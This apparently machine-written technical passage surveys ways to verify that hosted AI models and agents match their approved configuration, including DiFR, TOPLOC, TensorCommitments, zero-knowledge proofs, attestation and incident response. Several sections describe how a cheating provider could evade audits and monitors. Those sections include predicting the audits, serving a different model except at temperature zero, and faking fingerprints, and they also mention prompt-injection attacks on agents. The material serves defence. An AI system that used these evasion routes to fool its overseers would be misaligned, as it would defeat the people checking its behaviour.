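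The team also simulated a sampling bug that made the provider pick one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average shortfall did not reveal the bug, but a score based only on the largest shortfalls detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens. The same data can therefore support several tests, each suited to a different fault.

A simpler check, cross-entropy, needs no seed. It averages how unlikely each of the provider's tokens is under the trusted copy. However, a dishonest provider can adjust the temperature of a quantised model until this average matches what the claimed model would produce. In the team's tests, this adjustment made the cross-entropy check little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

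At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so a customer can use Token-DiFR without a shared seed. In a November 2025 test of this method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra both used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A high divergence score therefore shows that a company's configuration differs from the reference, but not that its answers are worse.

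A dishonest provider could serve the right model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all other requests. The customer can check ordinary traffic only if the provider accepts seeds and discloses its sampling code. The team has not tested Token-DiFR with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them.

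### Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC

Token-DiFR needs many tokens to detect a slightly altered model because that model usually picks the same tokens as the original. *Activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while producing each token, change even when the token stays the same. A modern model has at least 4,096 of them per token at each layer, so sending them all would take a lot of bandwidth.

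Activation-DiFR compresses them into a short fingerprint. The provider and verifier generate the same random matrix *P* from a shared seed. The provider multiplies its activations *a* by *P* and sends the result. The verifier does the same with its own activations *â* and measures the distance between the two:

$$d=\lVert Pa-P\hat a\rVert$$

For example, let *P* be the single row (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (1, 2) then give a fingerprint of 2.2. If quantisation changes the activations to (1.1, 1.8), the fingerprint becomes 2.1, so the distance between the two fingerprints is 0.1. A real fingerprint has more numbers, 2 to 32 per token in the main comparisons. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma shows that random projections like this roughly preserve distances.

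TOPLOC, an earlier method, records only the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and encodes their positions and values as a polynomial. According to Karvonen and colleagues, its single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantisation. The team therefore trained a new threshold for TOPLOC's fingerprints and compared how much data TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR needed to detect the 8-bit cache from 32 tokens with an AUC of 0.999. On Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different GPUs on the two sides, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

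Neither method checks how the provider chose its tokens, which explains why Activation-DiFR could not detect the wrong seed or temperature. A dishonest provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the text through the genuine one to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of cheating, because the provider still has to run the genuine model. But reading text is several times faster than generating it, so the provider could still save some computing time. Activation-DiFR therefore works best together with Token-DiFR, which would detect this because the small model's tokens would often differ from those the genuine model would choose with the same seed.

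### Auditing a random sample

An auditor does not have to check every response. If a share *p* of responses comes from another model and the auditor checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At $3 per million tokens, checking 300 answers of 500 tokens each would cost 45 cents, plus the cost of reading the prompts.

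The 95% figure assumes that every audit gives a correct verdict and that the provider cannot tell which responses the auditor will check. Weaker audits do much worse:

| Audit of 300 responses | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1% substituted, and every check is decisive | 95% |
| 1% substituted, and each check recognises a substitute half the time | 78% |
| 1% substituted, but the provider recognises 240 of the audits and answers those honestly | 45% |
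| One response in 10,000 substituted | 3% |
| The provider can predict every audit | 0% |

If each check recognises a substitute only half the time, the auditor needs about 600 responses to get back to a 95% chance of detection. A larger sample may not help if the provider can predict which responses will be checked. An operator that audited only refunds below $100, for example, would never catch a provider that altered only larger ones, however many it checked. The auditor should therefore choose which responses to check at random, after the provider has returned them.

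At a 1% false-positive rate per response, 300 audits would produce about three false alarms, the same as the expected number of substituted responses. Repeating Token-DiFR on a suspicious response would give almost the same score, so the auditor would need other evidence, such as an activation fingerprint.

A single response may also be too short for a decisive check. A 500-token answer is usually enough to reveal 4-bit weights, but not an 8-bit cache. Pooling responses provides more tokens, but if only 1% of the responses are substitutes, the other 99% dilute the evidence.

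### TensorCommitments

Both DiFR methods require the verifier to run the whole model on each audited response. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work with a *commitment*, a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it. The provider commits to the activations of every layer before it knows which layers the verifier will examine.

Suppose a provider wants to commit to two activations, 3 and 5. It draws a line through the points (1, 3) and (2, 5), which gives *f*(*X*) = 2*X* + 1. The commitment is a disguised form of the line's value at a secret point. If the secret point is 10, that value is 21. A one-time setup provides disguised values that let the provider compute the commitment without learning the secret point or the undisguised result.

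When the verifier asks for the first activation, the provider returns 3. As proof, it supplies the disguised value of (*f*(*X*) − 3)/(*X* − 1), which is 2. The verifier can check that 21 − 3 = 2 × (10 − 1) without seeing the secret numbers. To claim the activation was 4, the provider would need a proof that satisfied 21 − 4 = *q* × (10 − 1), which it cannot find without knowing the secret point.

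The real scheme uses polynomials with several variables, which are faster to fit to large tables of numbers. A tree combines the commitments, so the provider publishes a single 48-byte value with each answer. The verifier then picks some layers and asks for particular activations. It checks the inputs to each one against the commitment and recomputes the activation from the model's weights, allowing for rounding. The verifier needs the weights, but it recomputes so few values that it doesn't need a GPU.

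On Llama 2 13B, generating a 512-token answer took 10.2 seconds. The provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds (0.97% of the generation time), and the verifier's took about 12 milliseconds (0.12%). The commitment and its proofs took up 880 bytes per answer, not counting the data for recomputing the activations.

Baser and colleagues also simulated providers that cut costs. TensorCommitments detected 99% of cases in which the provider skipped layers, 92% in which it replaced weights with a compressed approximation, and 90% in which it used 4-bit arithmetic. TOPLOC detected 97%, 73% and 62%, respectively. These figures come from the team's own tests, reported in a preprint. Three of the team's members work for Theseus AI Labs, which partly funded the research.

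An audit can fail if the provider can predict which layers the verifier will check. By default, the verifier checks the layers that seem to influence the output most. A provider that knew this rule changed other layers, and the verifier missed every change. About 4% of those changes altered the answer. When the verifier chose layers at random, it missed only 20% of the changes, but 11% of all attempts both escaped detection and altered the answer. If the verifier mixes the two rules, a cheating provider risks detection at every layer, provided the verifier is able to check each one.

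TensorCommitments does not prove that the whole computation was correct. It can miss a change in a layer that the verifier did not select, or a change small enough to pass as rounding. It also depends on an honest setup, because anyone who kept the secret point could forge proofs. Several organisations can run the setup together to reduce this risk.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Customers of a closed model need a proof they can check without the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. Here, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer.

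Early proof systems were far too slow for an agent. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM needed 986 seconds to commit to one pass through Llama 2 13B and another 803 seconds to prove it. Doing this for every token of a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days. These systems also prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The real model can pick a different token when two are nearly tied, so an honest provider may be unable to prove its own answer.

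*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a November 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, describes a system that proves what the provider ran. The provider publishes a value called `model_id`, which, unlike an ordinary model identifier, is a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The provider generates answers with its normal software, which also records intermediate results. Afterwards, a separate program commits to these results and proves that randomly selected parts are correct within the limits of rounding. Anyone with the `model_id`, the request, the answer and the proof can check the proof on an ordinary CPU.

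The program selects its random checks using a hash of the answer and the commitment, so nobody has to send a challenge. But a dishonest provider could keep changing an irrelevant value until it got a selection that missed its errors. Song therefore assumes that the provider could make 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Over 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of success is about 1 in 2⁴¹. The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups: the processing of the prompt, the computation for the answer, and the choice of tokens.

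The proof guarantees only that less than half of the computation in each group is wrong. By default, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song reasons that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect most of the computation. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would take 2,073 checks instead of 315, making each proof about 6.6 times as much work.

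Even at the default limit, producing a proof takes a lot of computation. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth as many weights as the refund agent's model, took 450 seconds on a GPU and occupied 8 megabytes. It covered 153 checks, which is enough if an outside party supplies the random seed. The provider also has to publish a one-time setup proof, which took about an hour to produce and a minute to verify. Tests on larger models covered fewer checks or only one part of the system. Song's verification program checked one type of 8-megabyte proof in 10 milliseconds, so the provider does nearly all the computation.

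The security argument assumes that standard cryptographic components are sound. Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify parts of the argument, but the link to the actual software remains an assumption. Song has not yet proved that the version used for the 450-second test keeps the weights secret. An honest provider's proofs will fail if its GPU software makes larger rounding errors than `model_id` allows. Song measured errors this large in one configuration.

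### What these checks leave out

These methods are poor at catching a single changed token, even one that changes the agent's decision. In a 500-token answer, one token is 0.2%, far below the 50% limit in FlashProve-Next. The 105 checks of token choices would include that token only about 19% of the time, and the provider could try again. Token-DiFR could flag a token that the genuine model would never have chosen. But the verifier would also have excluded about one in every 2,000 to 2,500 tokens from honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, so one such token is weak evidence of tampering.

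None of these checks covers the agent's own code. If an intruder edits the system prompt on the operator's server to approve every refund, the provider still runs the correct model on the edited prompt, and the answer passes. The intruder could instead change the code that reads the answer, so that a $40 refund becomes a $400 payment. `model_id` covers the provider's hidden prompts but not the operator's instructions, which arrive with each request. An auditor can detect an edited prompt by comparing the request with the approved configuration, but needs access to the full request, including any customer data.

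The proof also doesn't cover tools. If a compromised database falsely shows a parcel as undelivered, the right model, working correctly, may issue a refund that nobody owes. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool results, and version 1 of the system excludes separate models such as an external filter. The operator therefore still needs digests for its own prompts and code, and other evidence for its tools.

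### Trust compared with hardware evidence

Remote attestation can cover the agent's code and prompts as well as the model, if the measured software records them. In return, the relying party has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the physical security of the server. The methods in this section don't rely on special hardware, so someone who extracts an attestation key with an interposer gains nothing against them. They require other kinds of trust:

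| Method | Who needs the weights | Reported time | What the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR | Provider and verifier | One pass through the model per audited answer | A sound reference copy, a suitable threshold and unpredictable audits |
| TensorCommitments | Provider and verifier | 0.1 seconds for the provider and 0.01 for the verifier, with a 13-billion-weight model | An honest setup and an unpredictable choice of layers |
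| FlashProve-Next | Provider only | 450 seconds of GPU time, with a 0.6-billion-weight model | Cryptographic assumptions and correct software |
| Remote attestation (Omega) | The protected machine | 0.2 seconds per request when reusing earlier measurements | The manufacturer, its firmware and the server's physical security |

Timing also affects which method a bank can use. Attestation can finish before the bank pays a $400 refund, but a random audit usually happens afterwards. Few customers would wait seven and a half minutes for a proof. An operator could use attestation to decide whether to let the agent act, then audit a sample of its answers later.

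A successful check must also be linked to the approved configuration. With FlashProve-Next, the auditor who tests the refund agent would have to request proofs during the tests and record the `model_id` in the report. The bank could then require the same value in later proofs.

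## Judging a detected change and responding to it

Suppose a monitor reports overnight that the refund agent no longer matches its approved configuration. Someone may have forgotten to record a patch, the provider may have updated its model without notice, or an intruder may have got in. Someone has to decide whether the agent may keep paying refunds before the operator knows which of these happened. That decision is much easier if the operator agreed on the steps beforehand.

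### From alarm to decision

1. Confirm the signal. For a file, this means computing the digest again. For a black-box test, it means repeating the test on new samples, because frequent tests produce false alarms.
2. Identify the changed layer. Comparing the manifest entry by entry shows which of the operator's own components differ. If they all match, the change is probably at the provider or in an outside tool.
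3. Look for an approved change or a provider's notice that explains the difference.
4. Obtain fresh attestation, if the machine supports it.
5. Limit high-impact permissions in the meantime.
6. Preserve the logs and a record of what was running.
7. Rerun the safety tests that the changed layer could affect.
8. Approve the new configuration, roll back to an earlier one or isolate the agent.

The company should limit the agent's permissions without waiting for the steps above. Holding refunds over $100 for a few hours does little harm, so software can do it at the first alarm. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to automate only pre-approved, clearly bounded containment actions and to leave material or ambiguous incidents to people. A hold on large refunds fits that description, but shutting down customer service overnight probably doesn't.

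According to the same guide, stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. An access token the refund agent has already received may still work at the bank after the operator stops the agent, and a task already under way may continue after the operator revokes the token. A serious incident therefore calls for both steps.

A change record explains an alarm only if its details match the detected change. A ticket for a prompt update on Tuesday does not account for a new adapter found the same day. *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control* requires, at level 2, a permanent record of every model change with the time, the authenticated person who made it, the type of change and the states before and after. If the recorded states include digests, software can compare them with what it finds on the machine. For a hosted model, the operator should look up the provider's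 change notice on the provider's site, since an attacker could send a false one by email.

Restarting a server erases the list of loaded adapters and the contents of GPU memory, so before making repairs, the operator should copy both if it can, along with the attestation evidence and the model names that the provider returned. OpenAI's guide also recommends recording who started each task, which tool the agent called, who approved the action and what resulted. With these records, an investigator can tell whether the bank blocked a fraudulent refund or paid it.

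The operator approves the new configuration by signing a new manifest after the tests. The operator isolates the agent by cutting off its tools, credentials and network, but leaves the machine switched on for the investigators.

### How likely is an attack?

An example with invented numbers shows how to combine the evidence from change records and attestation. Suppose one change in 1,000 is hostile. Attackers rarely file change records, so 90% of hostile changes lack one. 5% of benign changes also lack one, because people forget. Attestation fails after 50% of hostile changes and 1% of benign ones. The other hostile changes pass because they affect something that nobody measures.

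Out of a million changes, 1,000 are hostile and 999,000 are benign. Of these, 900 hostile changes and 49,950 benign ones have no record. The probability that a change without a record is hostile is therefore 900/50,850, or about 1.8%. If attestation also fails, 450 hostile and about 500 benign changes remain, and the probability rises to about 47%.

| Change record | Attestation | Hostile changes | Benign changes | Probability that the change is hostile |
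|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found | Passes | 50 | 939,560 | 0.005% |
| Found | Fails | 50 | 9,490 | 0.5% |
| Missing | Passes | 450 | 49,450 | 0.9% |
| Missing | Fails | 450 | 500 | 47% |

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Let *H* stand for a hostile change, *B* for a benign one, *M* for a missing record and *F* for failed attestation:

$$\frac{P(H\mid M,F)}{P(B\mid M,F)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(M\mid H)}{P(M\mid B)}\times\frac{P(F\mid H)}{P(F\mid B)}=\frac{1}{999}\times 18\times 50\approx 0.90$$

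Odds of 0.90 to 1 correspond to a probability of 47%. This result depends heavily on the share of all changes that are hostile, which few operators know. If only one change in 10,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 8%.

Multiplying the two factors also assumes that they are independent within each group. For example, benign changes without a record would have to fail attestation no more often than other benign changes. This is often untrue, because an engineer who installs a patch in a hurry may forget both to file a record and to send the verifier the new reference value.

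In the worst case, every benign change that fails attestation also lacks a record. There are then 9,990 benign changes with both problems instead of 500, and the probability of an attack falls from 47% to 4.3%. The overall rates stay at 5% and 1%, so an operator that knew only those rates would overestimate the probability of an attack elevenfold. The operator can avoid this by counting the past benign changes that had both problems. Dependence among the hostile changes has a much smaller effect and could move the 47% only to between 44% and 50%.

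A low probability can still justify a precaution. Suppose holding large refunds during an investigation costs $200 in staff time and would prevent a $50,000 loss if the change is hostile. The hold is worthwhile if the probability that the change is hostile exceeds 200/50,000, or 0.4%, as it does in every row of the table except the first. If shutting the agent down costs $5,000, the threshold is 10%, and only the last row exceeds it.

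### A response table

The table below applies this reasoning to the refund agent. With "full" permissions, the agent pays any refund within its normal limits. With "small refunds", a person has to approve anything over $100. With "drafts only", the agent proposes refunds and a person issues each one. With "none", the operator stops the agent and revokes its tokens.

| Changed layer | Explanation found? | Attestation state | Permissions for now | Next step |
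|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, adapter, prompt or tool code on the operator's machines | Yes, with matching digests | Valid | Full | Close the alert |
| The same | Yes | Failed, because the verifier lacks the new reference value | Small refunds | Test the configuration, then register its reference value |
| The same | No | Valid | Drafts only | Find out why attestation missed the change |
| Anything on the operator's machines, including serving software | No | Failed | None | Isolate the machine and investigate |
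| Serving software or driver | Yes, a security patch | Stale | Small refunds | Obtain fresh evidence and run a short set of tests |
| Hosted model or its filters | Yes, a provider's notice | Absent | Small refunds | Rerun the safety tests |
| Hosted model, or an unknown layer behind the API | No | Absent | Drafts only | Ask the provider and try another endpoint |
| Web address to which the agent sends its requests | No | Any | None | Restore the address, replace the keys and find out what data left |
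| Outside tool that has gained a new action | Yes | Absent | Full, without the new action | Review the new action |

These limits are a judgment about one agent that handles money. An agent that only drafts internal emails could keep working in most of these situations. The web address gets the strictest treatment because whoever controls it receives everything the agent sends. The last row follows OpenAI's advice on a read-only connector that gained the ability to write in an update. The new action stays blocked until its owner has reviewed it, but the existing actions can continue.

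### An announced model upgrade

Suppose the refund agent uses a pinned version of a hosted model. On March 1 the provider announces that it will retire that version on March 31 and names a successor. The operator knows in advance which layer will change and why, so it can start with the tests.

The operator sends the same 100 prompt-injection attacks to the agent with each version. The old version resists 95 and the new one 88. Two equally resistant versions would differ by at least this much about one time in ten, so the operator repeats the comparison with 500 attacks. The old version resists 475 and the new one 440, a difference that would occur by chance only about once in 10,000 comparisons. The operator adds an output filter, tightens the rules for the credit tool and tests again until the agent resists as many attacks as before.

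At level 2, the OWASP chapter calls for a gradual rollout, with automatic rollback if errors or filter alerts exceed agreed limits. The operator could begin by sending 5% of small refunds to the new version. The chapter also says that versions running side by side should not share caches, which can affect an agent's answers.

On the day of the switch, the monitor reports a new model name, which matches the change record. The operator has also sent the bank's verifier a new reference value for its own settings, so attestation of those settings succeeds. The provider offers no attestation for the model itself, and the table would normally restrict the agent to small refunds until it passes the safety tests. It has already passed them, so it can keep its full permissions. The old version will be gone after March 31, so the operator also approves a second model from another provider as a fallback.

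### An unexplained change at an endpoint

Now suppose the agent uses an open-weight model run by an outside host, and the alarm at 2:00 on Tuesday comes from an hourly test of that endpoint. Software immediately holds refunds above $100. A second test at 6:00, with new samples, confirms the change. The operator's own files match the manifest, the requests still go to the right address, and the host returns the same model name as before. The host has published no notice and offers no attestation.

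The table restricts the agent to "drafts only". An attack is still unlikely, because a missing notice is weak evidence when the host rarely announces changes. If 60% of benign changes there come without a notice, instead of the 5% in the earlier example, a missing notice raises the probability of an attack only from 0.1% to 0.15%. The attestation figures don't apply either, because attestation is missing here rather than failed. The better reason for the restriction is that the safety tests covered a configuration that may no longer be running.

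The operator next runs its 50 typical requests, ten of which the agent should refuse. The agent now carries out three of those ten. The operator has a trusted copy of the weights, so it also runs a rank-based test, which shows that the endpoint's answers no longer match the published model. The operator moves the agent to a second host that it had already approved, repeats the tests there, and restores full permissions that afternoon.

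On Thursday the first host replies that it has compressed the model to four bits. This explains the change but does not make it acceptable. The OWASP chapter requires operators that quantise a model to run the same safety tests on the compressed version, and it makes sense to apply that standard to hosts too. The agent has already failed some of those tests, so the operator stays with the second host.

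The operator also has to review the refunds the agent has already paid. The last clean test was at 1:00, and at 20 refunds an hour, the agent paid about 20 between that test and the alarm. But a single test can miss a change, so the operator should go back at least a day.

### Mistakes that hide or worsen a change

A monitor that automatically accepts each new state as its baseline will raise one alarm for a change and then stop reporting it. If an intruder loads an adapter on Monday and nobody reads that day's alert, the adapter is part of the baseline on Tuesday. FINOS recommends recording pinned versions so that provider changes are noticed instead of being "silently absorbed", and automatic acceptance defeats that purpose. The monitor can store the new state as "seen but not approved", which prevents repeated alerts while still allowing it to detect further changes. The new state should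 replace the baseline only with a signed approval given after the tests.

Too many alerts can be as ineffective as none. At the rates in the Bayesian example, an operator that makes 20 changes a week would see about one unrecorded change a week and roughly one hostile change a year. After 50 alerts about harmless changes, people may well stop investigating.

Better records would reduce the number of alerts about unrecorded changes. If the deployment software files change records automatically and the share of benign changes without a record falls from 5% to 1%, the operator gets about 11 of these alerts a year. The probability that each one reflects a hostile change then rises from 1.8% to 8%.

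Rolling back can restore a vulnerability that the update had fixed, and an intruder who got in through it could do so again. A retired hosted model may no longer be available, and a verifier that has deleted the old reference values will correctly reject the restored version. Before rolling back, the operator should check that the old version is still available, still approved and free of serious flaws discovered since. If any of these checks fails, restricting the agent to drafts is safer.

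A partial rollback, such as restoring the old weights but keeping the new chat template, leaves the operator running a combination that nobody has tested. At level 2, the OWASP chapter requires a rollback to restore the weights, settings, adapters and safety models together, or not at all. A full rollback is worth rehearsing before an emergency.

Matching digests do not prove that an agent's behaviour is unchanged. A live database, the provider's model or a malicious message can change what the agent does without altering a file on the operator's machine. Customer complaints about an agent therefore deserve investigation even when all its digests match.

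### Evidence from the agent's actions

An operator can also check what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared scientific computing clusters. Each agent has a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and how much data it may send. Software in the operating system records the agent's actions and sends a signed summary to a central verifier every second. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, removes its access to shared files, suspends it, or terminates it and revokes its credentials.

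The team staged four kinds of attack, including instructions hidden in data files and a compromised tool, and ran each three times. AEGIS detected all twelve runs, typically within half a second. By then the agent had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is little data but enough for a password. AEGIS raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7% per action.

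Li and colleagues did not test a replaced model, but AEGIS checks for violations of the profile whatever their cause. For the refund agent, a similar system could catch a substitute model that sent customer records to an unknown address, but would miss one that approved fraudulent refunds within the normal limits. The profile determines what counts as a violation. When the team reduced it to a list of permitted file paths, AEGIS detected none of the four attacks in a controlled comparison. AEGIS also relies on a sound operating system.

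### What standards and law require after a change

The most specific requirement is control 3.5.2 in the OWASP chapter. When a provider changes a model, its version or its routing, the operator must repeat the security evaluation before continuing to use the model in high-risk workflows. This is a level 2 control, and OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most production systems. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

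The control is hardest to comply with for routing changes, because some services switch to a fallback model in the middle of a task, when nobody can rerun a test suite. A practical solution is to test every permitted fallback in advance and block the others. The control also depends on the operator learning of the change, so an auditor should ask how the operator would detect a change that the provider did not announce.

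OpenAI's guide calls for a new security review after meaningful changes to an agent's access or operating environment. FINOS recommends revalidating models and agents after material changes, before they return to production. Neither sets a numerical threshold for what is meaningful or material, so the operator has to write its own list of changes that qualify.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI, but its guidance for agents is not ready. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), a discussion outline from January, covers predictive systems such as software that ranks job applicants. It proposes that organisations include AI components in their recorded baseline, extend their analysis of each change to its effects on the model's behaviour, and scan for vulnerabilities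 after significant changes to a model. It also warns that even minor configuration changes could greatly alter how a predictive system behaves.

Under the outline, the first full drafts were due by June 2026 and the final series, with a volume on agents, in 2027. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a concept paper and the outline after its October update. The new name follows an executive order that told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's separate guide to AI and cybersecurity, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025. An operator can use these documents for planning, but none is yet a finished standard to meet.

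In the European Union, the main legal question is whether a change counts as a *substantial modification* under the AI Act. A change made after a system goes on the market or into service is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the rules for high-risk systems. A change is also substantial if it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment.

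According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company that only uses or distributes a high-risk system can also take on the provider's obligations under Article 25(1) if it substantially modifies the system. The same can happen if it gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

The refund agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants generally would. Suppose an employer buys such an agent and replaces its language model. If the original assessment covered the replacement and its tests, the change is probably not substantial. If nobody foresaw the replacement and the new model makes the agent less accurate or easier to attack, the change may well be substantial, and the employer could become responsible as a provider. It therefore helps to describe expected model updates in the original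 assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines substantial modification along the chain of companies that supply and use AI, including a case on a high-risk system for HR and evaluation.

The obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, it postponed them to August 2, 2028, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 address only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the obligations is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). Until that guidance appears, an employer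 that changes its hiring agent's model can at least keep the change record and the test results from before and after the change. It would need both to argue that the modification was not substantial.
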